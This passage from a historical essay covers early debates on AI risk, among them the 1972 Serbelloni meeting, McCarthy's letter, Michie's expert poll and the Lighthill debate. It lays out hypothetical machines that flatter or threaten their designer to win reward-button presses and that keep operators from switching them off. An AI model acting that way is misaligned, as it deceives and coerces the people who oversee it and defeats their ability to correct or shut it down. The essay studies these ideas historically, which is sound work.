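Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had run Project MAC at MIT, was much more openly worried. Pamela McCorduck recorded his views in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. Fredkin expected artificial intelligences to have independent goals eventually, whatever people did, because it is very hard to keep a machine "a million times smarter than you as your slave". He also thought that people would lose touch with them, because in the time it took someone to ask two machines what they were discussing, the machines would exchange more words than all the people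 who have ever lived.

Fredkin did not believe that stopping research could prevent this. He said that five dollars now bought a better machine than five million dollars had twenty years earlier, so a newspaper boy would one day be able to afford the hardware for AI. Governments could stop the boy only by making the use of electricity a capital offence worldwide. Like Good, Fredkin thought that a very clever machine could keep people from switching it off, for example by offering a cure for some disease. McCarthy suggested asking an artificial intelligence what to do, which resembles Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it. Fredkin objected that someone with bad intentions might have the machine first.

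Others had also considered competition between countries. In a 1966 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, a writer named Cade argued that a country with a superhuman machine would gain most by letting it see and decide everything. Countries would then have to choose between surrendering control to their own machine and being dominated by a country that had already done so. Cade's account of how two rival powers would behave is more plausible than Good's friendly summit conference.

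### Who read Good, and why no research followed

In the 1965 paper, Good found it "curious" how seldom anyone outside science fiction made the point about the intelligence explosion. He cited his own 1951 review, the IBM lecture and the 1962 essay for it.

At least some of Good's readers were interested in the machine's design. Howard Campaigne of the National Security Agency listed a May 1963 draft in the bibliography of his 1964 talk, which JF Ptak Science Books reproduces. The draft's title there is about memory, meaning and "economical construction", and the entry comes just after a paper on the machine recognition of Morse code. The 1970 paper attracted some attention because Good let slip information in it about secret wartime computing.

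A few people did read Good for the social consequences of his machine. One of his papers was among the reading for the 1972 meeting at the Villa Serbelloni. In a 1974 article called "The Ignorance Explosion", Julius Lukasiewicz echoed the opening of the 1965 paper almost word for word, then added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant. But he thought that a merely intelligent person could hardly hope to predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do. Good's argument became widely known only much later, through works such as Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes it at length.

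One reason for the lack of research is that no program could improve itself in the way Good described, so there was nothing to experiment on. But that can't be the whole explanation, because someone could have studied on paper how operators might come to depend on a machine's advice, or tried to make small learning programs pursue the wrong goal. Samuel had already described in a footnote how a program could satisfy its own measure of performance perfectly without learning anything.

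Fredkin blamed his colleagues' attitude. He told McCorduck that they were annoyed when he raised the subject. Some admitted that he was right but thought it would be "a great disservice to the world" to mention it, and others told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming. He believed that this would be too late, because a machine might do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. This is only Fredkin's account of other people's opinions, but it is consistent with the field's reliance on a few sponsors. But Minsky told McCorduck that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. Both men had run large research groups at MIT, but neither seems to have assigned anyone to work on the question.

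Good's argument also gave researchers little reason to work on safeguards. In 1965 he told them that human survival depended on building the machine early and that the machine would explain how to control it. By 1970 he was calling for people to prepare safeguards, but in a new environmental journal that few computer scientists were likely to see. He had sat on the first steering committee of the British study group on AI, so he knew how to start an association, but there is no sign that he or anyone else started one to work on safeguards.

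## The 1972 Villa Serbelloni meeting and Donald Michie's poll

In 1970 Good hoped that someone would start an association to discuss the dangers of very intelligent machines. Donald Michie, a close friend from their wartime codebreaking, came closest to doing so. From 11 to 15 June 1972, Michie and nine other men met at the Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como, to discuss how machine intelligence might affect society.

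### Michie's request to the Rockefeller Foundation

Michie first raised the idea with the foundation in August 1970, and the two sides corresponded for almost two years before the meeting. In April 1971 he promised a discussion of "some very startling social repercussions". His plan at that stage covered only threats, such as unemployment and military danger.

The meeting's working title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it took place the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell, who found the correspondence in the archives, considers the change significant because it moved the subject from morality to consequences, which could be good or bad. The change also made the subject less demanding, because a group can spend a week forecasting implications without anyone having to change what they do afterwards.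 Discussing responsibility raises the question of what a researcher ought to do, and one possible answer is to refuse some of the work, as Wiener did in 1947.

### Gregory's paper

Michie had not yet written anything substantial on the subject. To show the foundation what he had in mind, he sent it "Social Implications of Intelligent Machines", a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, the psychologist who had helped him set up the Edinburgh department. The foundation consulted Jacob Bronowski of the Salk Institute, who thought a conference "on the same theme and standard" certainly deserved support.

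Gregory began with the meaning of intelligence, which psychologists had not agreed on. He thought the social effects of intelligent machines would vary greatly with the kind of intelligence they had, and suggested that the worst effects might be avoidable if machine intelligence were substantially different from human intelligence.

Gregory then turned to the history of engineering, including clocks, steam engines and buses. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and residents became ill. Gregory concluded that "important effects arise from completely unnoticed origins". This is a good reason to study social history, but also a reason to be cautious about forecasting, because an expert on horse-drawn buses would have been no better than anyone else at predicting an illness caused by bad drains.

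Gregory had studied moral sciences at Cambridge, where Bertrand Russell taught him, and he thought the most important questions might be about "the ethics of responsibility". He discussed at length the prospect of a machine judge. He thought that whether to have one was a moral question, which nobody could settle by measuring the machine's results. Even if a machine judge made fewer mistakes than human judges, its error rate would not establish who was answerable when it wrongly sent someone to prison.

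By 1970 Gregory had moved to Bristol and gone back to research on vision. He did not attend the meeting that his paper had helped get funded.

### Who went and who was missing

Six of the ten participants worked in the United States. John McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Alan Robinson from Syracuse University, and Peter Will, a specialist in industrial robots, from IBM. Daniel Bobrow, who had written the algebra program STUDENT, and Robert Taylor, who had spent five years at ARPA, both worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Takayasu Ito came from Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. The British participants were Michie, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Michie had also invited Seymour Papert of MIT, Nils Nilsson of Stanford and Bernard Meltzer of Edinburgh, but they could not come.

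Balfour was the only member without a background in the field. Michie chose him for his personal interest in machine intelligence and called him the "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, told the foundation afterwards that besides "computerologists" the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". The group had no trade unionist either, although unemployment had been on Michie's list of threats from the start. The American commission on automation had included three union leaders in 1966.

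The papers Michie collected for the meeting were similarly narrow. They included Gregory's paper, Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a recent article by Joseph Weizenbaum on the computer's effect on society. But they also included two papers that don't mention social implications, one by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on representing knowledge in a computer and one by Green on programs that answer questions by proving theorems. They did not include Wiener's 1960 article, which contains the most careful argument about loss of control then in print.

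### The risks, the countermeasures and the joint conclusion

Green wrote up the discussion as an outline, which remained unpublished. It contains six risks:

- People lose freedom because they hand over decisions to machines.
- People lose control because they cannot understand complex systems.
- Automatic networks that run cities disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence helps political megalomaniacs.
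- Better methods of detecting, persuading and coercing people make a "democratic tyranny" possible.
- Countries compete ruthlessly with one another in machine intelligence.

None of these risks requires a machine cleverer than people. A government can use a large database to find its opponents even if the computer only looks up names, and a city can become dependent on a network that nobody fully understands even if every part of it is conventional. Powell's criticism that the group focused narrowly on machines with human-level intelligence is fair as a description of how its members talked about timing, but it fits their list of risks much less well.

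The group suggested that the state might monitor and control access to large databases to prevent megalomaniacs from misusing computers. Bobrow favoured this idea. The group also considered identifying "critical links in society" where monitoring could happen. Such measures might stop a private conspirator or a rogue official, but if a megalomaniac won an election, they would give him control of the databases and the monitoring, worsening the fifth risk on the list.

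To keep complex systems under control, the group proposed research on programs that could understand other programs, and on systems that could understand other systems. In *Nature* the following February, Michie added audits of computer programs, and programs that would teach people how the systems they used worked. These suggestions address the right problem, since Wiener had warned that people may understand a machine's actions too late. A program that explains another program in ordinary language could help people understand it sooner. But people would need a way to check the explanations, and if they could easily do that, they might not need the program. Most of the countermeasures also called for more of the research that the participants already did, and none would have slowed that research down.

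The outline contains roughly as many benefits as risks. The group expected computers to enlarge the mental life of ordinary people, to help artists, composers and writers, and to make a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to science. Michie was particularly hopeful about manufacturing. He wrote that mass production had made goods uniform, and that intelligent factories might restore the variety people associated with craftsmen. A hobbyist might build his own house or publish his own writings. The group could not agree whether it would be good for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies", so Green recorded this as controversial.

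All the participants signed a short conclusion for the foundation. They wrote that work in "computer science and automation" was already having important social consequences, but that machine intelligence would take longer to be "developed to any significant degree". They did not commit to any further work. This was odd, because if ordinary computing was already having important effects and could cause most of the risks the group had identified, there was something to study at once.

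### McCarthy's letter

The clearest statement of the case for waiting is McCarthy's letter to Michie of 21 April 1972, which set out in eleven points the position he would take at the meeting.

McCarthy began by saying that it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He did not know how long this would take, because the work still needed fundamental discoveries, perhaps of the kind that Newton or Einstein made. It might take anywhere from five to five hundred years. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him as still giving a range of "five to 500 years" in 1977, when he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

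McCarthy thought it quite unlikely that robots and people would ever live as equal partners, as they do in much science fiction, because a machine that equalled a person would become much more intelligent as soon as it ran on the next generation of computers. This argument is simpler than Good's because it relies only on manufacturers continuing to improve computers, and the machine does not have to design anything. It is also less certain than McCarthy made it sound, since a program that runs ten times as fast may still reach the same wrong answer. But more speed does allow programs that search through possibilities, such as Samuel's checkers program, to make better decisions.

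McCarthy also thought machines were unlikely to want freedom or power. Human motivation is complicated, he argued, and someone would have to go to some trouble to program it. He thought it would be "easier and better" to have computers tell people how to reach their goals within given constraints. Samuel had made a similar argument against Wiener. Wiener's bottle factory example is a problem for both arguments, because the factory's owner went bankrupt after leaving out a constraint, even though his machine had no ambitions.

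McCarthy's answer was that people could devise "adequate safeguards" that would let them understand the consequences of a computer's advice before they acted on it, though he did not describe any. He also believed that AI would help people understand the effects of different policies much better than they did in 1972. His answer is reasonable for the bottle factory, whose owner could ask what would happen after six months of maximum production, but weaker for Wiener's war machine, which leaves people no time to ask.

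He thought the largest unknown was the effect on human motivation. He wondered whether people would still find something to do if they could discover everything and do anything the laws of physics allow. He also wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover and whether humanity would want to occupy the whole galaxy. By contrast, he expected the developments possible with existing knowledge to bring only ordinary gains in productivity, with smaller social consequences than the arrival of computer terminals in homes.

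### The reward button

In the seventh and eighth points of his letter, McCarthy distinguished two ways people might achieve AI. They might understand intelligence and write programs based on that understanding, which was his own approach and the one he thought most likely to succeed. Or they might build a system that improves itself without anyone understanding the improvements. He thought the second approach could be dangerous if people took it without precautions. A machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, he wrote, might find it easier to do so "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

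A reward is a way to train a machine without explaining the task to it, much as people train dogs with biscuits. The designer presses a button when the machine does something good. The machine keeps track of which actions came before a press, and does more of whatever seems to produce one. The designer presses the button to show approval, but the machine has no separate idea of good work and only searches for actions that lead to presses.

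Suppose such a machine gives a businessman financial advice, and he presses the button whenever he is pleased. At first the machine can influence him only through the advice, so it earns presses by giving advice that turns out well. A more capable machine may discover that flattery works too. If careful analysis takes it ten hours and flattery takes a minute, and both earn one press, its learning will favour flattery. A machine that also runs the businessman's payroll and understands people very well may discover that he will press the button all day if it threatens not to pay his staff. It can do this without resenting him or wanting power for its own sake, because it is finding easier and easier ways to get what its designer set it up to get.

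Samuel's checkers program also learned from a measure of success, but it could not tamper with that measure, because no legal move in checkers changes how many pieces a player has to capture to win. In McCarthy's example, a person does the scoring, and people can be flattered, deceived or frightened. The same person is also supposed to notice when something has gone wrong and turn off the machine, so that protection is lost too once the machine has learned to manipulate him.

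In 1970 Good had described how a machine might choose and pay its own operators so that they would leave it switched on, but he did not explain very well why it would do this. McCarthy's example supplies a reason, because nobody presses the reward button of a machine that is switched off. The example also undermines McCarthy's argument, four points earlier, that a machine would seek power only if somebody deliberately programmed it to. The machine with the reward button ends up controlling a person although nobody programmed it to want control.

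McCarthy devoted one sentence to the example and added that existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous, which was true in 1972. But he did not say what the precautions might be or who should work them out. His reassurance about the rest of AI also depended on his own approach prevailing, which it did not. Powell notes that researchers largely abandoned the kind of AI that the Serbelloni group worked on and turned to neural networks, which learn from examples. She concludes that the harms the group predicted came about through methods its members had not considered. McCarthy, at least, had considered something close to them, since a neural network can improve through training without its makers understanding exactly what has changed.

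### Why McCarthy thought policy could wait

McCarthy's ninth point was that people could put off deciding how to use human-level AI until they knew more about it. He expected that anyone who understood AI well enough to build it would also know much more about the effects of different policies. Once people had an intelligent system, one of the first things they could ask it was what would happen under each policy.

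This argument has some merit, because a detailed safety rule written in 1972 for a machine that depended on undiscovered principles would very likely have been useless. But McCarthy's first reason assumes that nobody can build AI without understanding it, and his eighth point had just described how someone might. The plan to ask the machine also fails when people most need it, because a machine that has learned to manage its designer will give whatever answer gets the button pressed.

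McCarthy's range of dates also makes waiting risky. A ten-year delay would do almost no harm if human-level AI was five hundred years away, but if it was five years away, people would have the machine before the delay ended. He gave no odds for the early dates, so readers can't judge the size of the risk from his letter.

He ended by saying he was "somewhat doubtful" about the meeting and that the participants might just waste each other's time, but he still attended.

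### The poll

Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when machines would have roughly the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years, and when there would be significant industrial spin-off. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, unaffected or allowed to atrophy, and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'".

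He put the same questions to a larger group of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it, and published the results in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. The published version also covered how soon the field would contribute to the study of the brain, and the reverse. Muehlhauser gives the forecasts for adult human intelligence as percentages:

| Expected time from 1972 | Share of answers |
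|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| More than 20 and up to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Fifty years after the poll was 2022, so about three-fifths of these experts expected human-level machines too soon. They were still more cautious than the field's reputation suggests. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that their median answer of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with six public predictions from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than thirty years away. People who make predictions in public are probably more optimistic than colleagues who only answer a questionnaire.

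Most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human culture. Of those who rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

Only 27% of respondents expected intelligent machines within twenty years, while about half thought the risk of takeover substantial or worse. If roughly the same people answered both questions, some of those worried about takeover must have expected the machines to take more than twenty years. Some respondents probably thought that machines would enrich human culture and also that they might take over, which is consistent if the good effects come first.

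The poll has serious limits. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie published very little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, though the papers Powell found link it closely to him. Michie did not report how he chose the 67 people or how many others declined to answer. Only 63 gave a date for human-level machines, and he gave no number for the takeover question, so "about half" could mean half of sixty people or half of thirty.

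The answer options also affect how the results should be read. Grace thinks the poll offered only about five dates, apparently with none between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected a machine in thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. That alone could have made the median later than respondents expected. Michie did not ask how confident they were, so a wild guess counted as much as a considered judgment. On takeover, none of the three answers he reported fits someone who thought the risk was small but large enough to justify some research. Judging by his letter, McCarthy might have held that view.

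Michie acknowledged the poll's main weakness, writing that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop or what its social effects would be, and that a poll could only sample "subjective opinion". He wanted more objective studies to replace it. Gregory would have objected that some of the questions were not about quantities.

### Was "too early" an excuse?

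Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed that 1972 was too early to speculate about social effects, because they filled in forecasts and listed detailed risks, some of which later turned out to be accurate. In Powell's view, they wanted to postpone action, partly because their funding was under threat and partly because they were confident about what AI would do for the world.

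The argument about money mainly concerns Michie. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was then reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council and was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie knew about the review and was fighting it, writing in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". His robotics research was at risk of losing its grant, which gave him an obvious reason to emphasize the benefits of robots. Powell suggests that this pressure explains why a meeting planned around threats ended with a list that balanced them against benefits.

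The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Lighthill dated his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, July 1972, a month after the meeting. According to *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, the survey never went to the council's governing body, which formally remained committed to increasing its support for machine intelligence. Michie had good reason to worry in June, but he could not yet know the outcome. There are also less suspicious reasons to discuss benefits. People deciding what to do about a technology need to know what they would give up by restricting it, and several participants worked for companies that hoped to sell it.

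Balfour, a banker with no laboratory to protect, also told Michie that he was unsure whether the time was right "to embark on any such exercise", so fear for research grants does not explain his doubts. It also does not explain why Michie, who had the most to lose, tried harder than any other participant to continue.

Powell treats McCarthy's case separately, as a matter of optimism more than money. The words "too early to speculate" come from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, who wrongly believed that McCarthy had refused to attend. In his letter, McCarthy did not object to speculation. He speculated in most of its eleven points, but he wanted to postpone making policy based on such guesses.

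McCarthy also does not seem to have written the letter to protect a budget. He never mentioned money, and he volunteered the example of a machine that controls its designer, which a person anxious to reassure sponsors would have left out. He may have expected Michie to pass the letter on, and a copy did end up in the foundation's files. But his reasons for waiting followed from his beliefs about AI, some of which he held for years afterwards. The better criticism is that his reasons were not good enough. He had identified a way machines could become dangerous without anybody understanding them, yet he recommended waiting for an understanding that might never come.

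Powell's argument is stronger for the group as a whole. Its members signed a statement that social consequences were already arriving, but most then showed no interest in studying them. The immaturity of machine intelligence cannot excuse this, because databases and computer networks were already in use. Powell accepts that establishing how money and conviction combined in each man's case will take more research.

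### Michie's attempts to continue

In *Nature*, Michie described the meeting as an early stage of a study that would take several years. In 1973 he applied for £4,000 to fund the first two years. He planned to consult the same working party again and to add expert witnesses on educational and political questions, which he admitted the group had treated only "superficially". Balfour advised against the plan because there "seemed rather little support" from the other members.

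Michie then tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants. He became frustrated with his colleagues and began to look for what he called "broadening influences". He invited Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford, and thought Hurst should write the book if there ever was one. He also invited Shirley Williams, a minister in Britain's Labour government. Michie had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a socialist, so Labour was a natural place for him to look for political allies. He also separated the planned meeting from his machine intelligence workshops to suit the people from outside the field. These changes came close to what Olson had recommended in 1972, but by then the computer scientists had lost interest.

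In 1977 Michie raised social implications at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad, where he called for cooperation between East and West. Sometime between 1973 and 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on the philosophy, social implications and practice of machine intelligence. His recommended preliminary reading was the 1973 study by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, who had also asked experts for forecasts.

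## The 1973 Stanford conference, the Delphi forecast and the Lighthill debate

While Michie was trying to continue the Serbelloni study, he was also defending machine intelligence against James Lighthill, who had advised Britain's Science Research Council that the central part of the field was not making progress. In August 1973 Michie introduced a recording of their debate at the third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held at Stanford University. In its October newsletter, SIGART (1973) reported more than 730 registrations, compared with about 400 for the previous conference in London. IJCAI's *Time Table* (1973) lists the recording, in which Lighthill attacked general-purpose robots, on the Tuesday afternoon, followed by a discussion of the social implications of AI in the same room.

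### Lighthill's argument

The Science Research Council, the main sponsor of AI in Britain, had wanted an outsider's opinion, and Lighthill had never worked in the field. He divided AI research into three parts. The first was advanced automation, which meant machines for particular practical jobs, such as industrial robots. The second was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. The third was work on robots and programs that were supposed to show general intelligence. Lighthill called this third part a "bridge" because its researchers claimed that it connected the other two. He wanted the council to go on supporting automation and brain research, but he thought the bridge work was bound to fail.

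This division made Lighthill's conclusion easier to reach. A program that did something useful could count as automation, and one that explained something about the mind could count as brain research, which left the bridge category with only the work that had not yet succeeded. Michie defended AI as a science in its own right, whose value did not depend on automation or brain research.

Lighthill's main argument was the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a program looks further ahead. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at every step, and its computer checks a million plans a second. The table shows how long the computer would take to check every plan, and how long it would take if the robot knew enough to rule out all but two actions at each step.

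| Steps in the plan | Ten actions at each step | Two actions at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| 10 | nearly 3 hours | 0.001 seconds |
| 15 | about 32 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | about 3 million years | 1 second |

With ten actions to choose from at each step, a computer a thousand times faster could plan only three more steps in the same time, so waiting for better hardware would not help much. Knowledge helps far more, as the last column shows, and it had made DENDRAL successful. But DENDRAL's knowledge covered only chemistry. A general-purpose robot would need similar knowledge about nearly everything it met, and nobody in 1973 knew how to supply it.

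Lighthill first said that the combinatorial explosion would put AI's goals permanently out of reach, then conceded that people might achieve them in principle, though not in "our lifetimes". In 2026 AI programs write software, converse about almost any subject and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The barrier was therefore not permanent, although Lighthill and his three opponents, who had all died by the end of 2011, did not live to see these programs.

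### The televised debate

The BBC filmed the debate at the Royal Institution in London on 4 July 1973, under the title "The General Purpose Robot is a Mirage". Lighthill spoke for about fifteen minutes. In reply, Michie showed a film of an Edinburgh robot assembling a toy car, John McCarthy listed the field's achievements, and Richard Gregory stressed the benefits of the research.

Michie also challenged Lighthill to double the stakes in an existing bet on computer chess, but Lighthill declined. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, had bet Michie, McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match by 1978. Levy won the bet, and Lighthill would have won too if he had accepted.

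L. Stephen Coles, who edited SIGART's newsletter, thought that Lighthill had lost the debate. Coles was hardly neutral, since he worked on robots at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and the programme had opened with pictures of SRI's robot, Shakey. But he was less sure that ordinary viewers would agree. Each of Lighthill's opponents had about a third as much time as Lighthill, and none of them could speak for the other two or sum up, so they could only attack separate weaknesses in his case. The BBC had also cut many audience remarks about the value of intelligent robots to industry. It broadcast the remaining 80 minutes in Britain on 30 August, a week after the Stanford conference ended.

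Coles wondered how the Science Research Council would respond in its next round of funding. Muehlhauser quotes a later history which says that the government decided, on the basis of Lighthill's report, to end support for AI in all but two universities. That account is hard to reconcile with the council's formal commitment to increase its support, though individual laboratories could still lose grants. In the United States, Nils Nilsson of SRI later dated the field's "boomtimes" from about 1975, so the report did not stop AI research generally.

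In Coles's account, nobody in the debate discussed how general-purpose robots would affect the people who worked or lived alongside them. Lighthill had little reason to raise the subject, because he thought no such robots were coming. His opponents needed to show that their research deserved funding, and discussing its dangers would not have helped.

### The Delphi study

The advance programme, IJCAI's *Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1973), lists 88 contributed papers. Only one has a title about AI's effects on society, the forecasting study by Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of Lockheed's research laboratory, and Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of SRI. It was the last paper in a Monday afternoon session that also covered chess and the synthesis of organic chemicals. During that session, Seymour Papert and other well-known researchers gave tutorial lectures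 in another hall.

Firschein and colleagues did not expect human-level machines soon, and wrote that machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought. They studied social effects because computer applications were becoming more sophisticated and therefore more influential. By that reasoning, the subject was worth studying even if Lighthill was right about general-purpose robots.

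They first divided AI into areas and imagined products that might result from progress in each. Then they asked experts in the field when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also asked about the product's applications and wider implications, and whether each of these was possible and whether it was desirable.

This was a better design than Michie's poll, whose results they also printed, because a forecast about a particular product is easier to check than one about adult human intelligence. Asking for two dates also helped, since a prototype in a laboratory may have no effect on anyone outside it. They also separated possibility from desirability, so an expert could predict something without approving of it.

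In a Delphi study, the organisers question experts in several rounds. The experts answer separately and anonymously, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague or has to defend an opinion in public. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons given, and the experts may revise their answers. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey had developed the method at RAND, which used it in the 1960s for forecasts on subjects including automation, population and the prevention of war.

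In an invented example, five experts first predict a product for 1978, 1980, 1985, 1995 and 2010. After seeing a summary of the group's answers, they change their predictions to 1980, 1983, 1985, 1990 and 1995. The median, or middle answer, is still 1985, but the range has shrunk from 32 years to 15. The group now looks more certain, although nobody has learned anything new about the product. Experts with different information may correct one another's mistakes this way, but if they all share the same optimism, another round will only make them agree more closely on a date that is too early.

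The panel thought automatic diagnostic equipment would be highly significant, as would a "personal biological model", which could help hospital staff monitor a patient in intensive care. Another application was finding facts and references in libraries. The possible implications included more useful databases, because people would organise and use the data better, but also "greater opportunity for censorship".

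Progress in diagnosis shows why it was sensible to ask for two dates. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that identified serious infections and recommended drugs. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors, but hospitals did not adopt it for routine use. Researchers were still developing computer models of individual patients in the 2020s. Finding facts and references became routine for anyone with an internet connection. The warning about censorship was sound, since governments and companies now use programs to filter far more text than human censors could read.

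Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1974) presented the subject to a wider audience of engineers in *IEEE Spectrum* the next summer. They reviewed machines for control, identification, diagnosis, teaching and games, and discussed possible disadvantages as well as advantages. According to the subheading, some robots were already at work, while "automatic thinkers" might "control" the future (the quotation marks around "control" are in the original).

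### Money, applications and a public discussion

Andee Rubin, a researcher at MIT and the University of Southern California, organised the session on social implications that followed the Lighthill tape. She wanted to discuss matters of immediate relevance, so she prepared three pages of questions about who was paying for AI and why. Officials came to answer them from ARPA, the Air Force's research office and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which was the main civilian sponsor of basic science.

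The audience first asked how much money there was and how the agencies distributed it. When people grew impatient with fact-finding, they asked what the agencies hoped to do in areas such as speech understanding and computer vision. They also asked how they could influence decisions if they disliked an agency's direction. This question was timely because the Mansfield Amendment required ARPA to favour research tied to its military mission. Muehlhauser mentions the amendment among the causes of AI's difficulties in the 1970s.

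By the end, Rubin's audience had moved from discussing budgets to discussing whether the good and bad uses of a piece of pure research should affect a scientist's decision to pursue it. This was a question of responsibility, a word Michie's Serbelloni meeting had dropped from its title. Quite a few people wanted to keep talking, and some suggested working through existing groups such as Computer People for Peace. Rubin collected names for a mailing list. She reported that the discussion was often heated and that people liked being able to ask pointed questions of those who made the decisions.

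On Thursday morning, Robert Anderson of the University of Southern California and RAND chaired a session on AI's impact on science, technology and society, but the participants mainly discussed why researchers had paid so little attention to practical applications. They largely rejected two explanations, that applications would distract researchers from their main goals and that researchers could not reach people who understood practical problems. They thought a third explanation was important, that nobody yet knew how to put a large body of knowledge into a form a program could use. The participants treated this as a problem to solve, whereas Lighthill, whose criticism was similar, treated it as a reason to give up.

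Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped develop DENDRAL, gave them a checklist for choosing an application. The problem should be neither too easy nor too hard, and there should be an agreed way of representing it, an expert willing to share knowledge with programmers, and some way to measure progress. Feigenbaum also asked whether the relevant facts formed a small universe "almost uncoupled from other possible universes". This is good advice for building a working program, but it may encourage designers to overlook the program's social effects, which arise because a hospital or a court is connected to the world around it. The newsletter's partial list of considerations included nothing about the people a program would affect.

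On the Wednesday evening, the computer consultant Louis Fein moderated a public discussion of how much human intelligence computers could and should equal or exceed. IJCAI announced that the speakers would include Edward Fredkin and Joseph Weizenbaum, and would consider whether some intelligent behaviour might be "unethical to emulate". This was the only one of the three discussions with both "could" and "should" in its title.

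### Kling's criticism

Rob Kling of the University of California, Irvine, thought much of this discussion had missed the point, and explained why in *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), published in the October newsletter. Kling was an AI researcher, and the conference schedule included his talk "Fuzzy Planner", on extending the AI programming language PLANNER to handle inexact concepts.

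Kling complained that Fein's panel had treated AI as a branch of theoretical psychology, or as a source of remote possibilities such as an automated courtroom judge, and had ignored the more likely products that Firschein and colleagues had presented two days earlier. He conceded that AI might eventually change how people saw themselves and that this could be its deepest effect. But he thought researchers served their own interests when they dwelt on psychology and passed over the technologies their sponsors wanted. He expected those technologies to matter most for the next ten or twenty years.

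Kling's harshest remark was that periodic attention to social impacts "serves a ritual function". He compared it to speaking up for motherhood and apple pie. It lets researchers appear responsible, and they have an interest in concluding that their work will have mostly benign effects. For the AI community, he wrote, analysing social impacts was therefore "neither a serious nor dispassionate venture". The conference gave him some evidence, including an "impact" session mostly about finding more applications. Rubin's session is evidence against his view, because participants cross-examined the officials who pay for their work, which they had no need to do if they only wanted to look responsible.

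Kling agreed with the people at Rubin's session that military use was serious, but he thought they focused too much on sponsors. Even if NSF paid for all AI research, engineers at Air Force laboratories would still read the published papers, and would be failing at their jobs if they did not try to use the results. Exchanging an Air Force grant for an NSF grant would therefore not keep a technique out of weapons. Kling wanted to ask who was likely to use the technique, though he accepted that any single dominant sponsor could shape the field. Norbert Wiener had recognised the same difficulty in 1947 but withheld his paper from a missile engineer anyway, as a protest, and researchers in 1973 could still do the same.

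Kling's main argument about users was that large organisations would get AI systems first, because the systems would be expensive and need skilled staff. A system that helped its owner influence other people would then widen the gap between the powerful and the weak, even if nobody intended this and the machine worked correctly.

Kling based the argument on ordinary computing. Finance and police departments were among the first parts of city government to automate, and many of the most advanced applications were in the Defense Department. He knew of no military or police computing that had made those organisations more humane. He also pointed out that organisations do not automatically do whatever their machines make possible. The FBI, for example, could have added the outcomes of cases to its arrest files with little technical difficulty, but did not.

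Kling's medical example challenged the Delphi panel's enthusiasm for diagnostic machines. Middle- and upper-class Americans could easily get good care, he argued, while many rural people and poor people in cities could not. He drew on the sociologist Robert Alford, who described American medicine as a stable contest between independent doctors and an alliance of hospitals, researchers, administrators and medical companies. Costly machines would mostly strengthen that alliance. The benefits might reach the people with the greatest need, but only slowly, and there were probably cheaper ways to help them. Nobody could learn any of this from an accurate forecast of when the machine would go on sale.

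Kling also described a system that the Mead company was developing to find legal precedents. It could help lawyers far from a large law library, but it cost about $50,000 a year, so only the larger firms could afford it. He compared it to electricity, which had reached the American countryside because somebody underwrote the cost.

In a note, Kling added that powerful computers with about 65K of memory might cost only several hundred dollars in the 1980s, but that this might not make legal information much cheaper, since collecting the data accounted for much of the expense. He was right about the computers, as Commodore introduced a home computer with 64K of memory for $595 in 1982. The major commercial legal databases stayed expensive for many years, so his argument about power held up well over the ten or twenty years he had in mind. But from the 1990s, universities, courts and eventually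 Google put large numbers of American decisions online for anyone to read, including people who could never have paid Mead.

### The dispute over who was an expert

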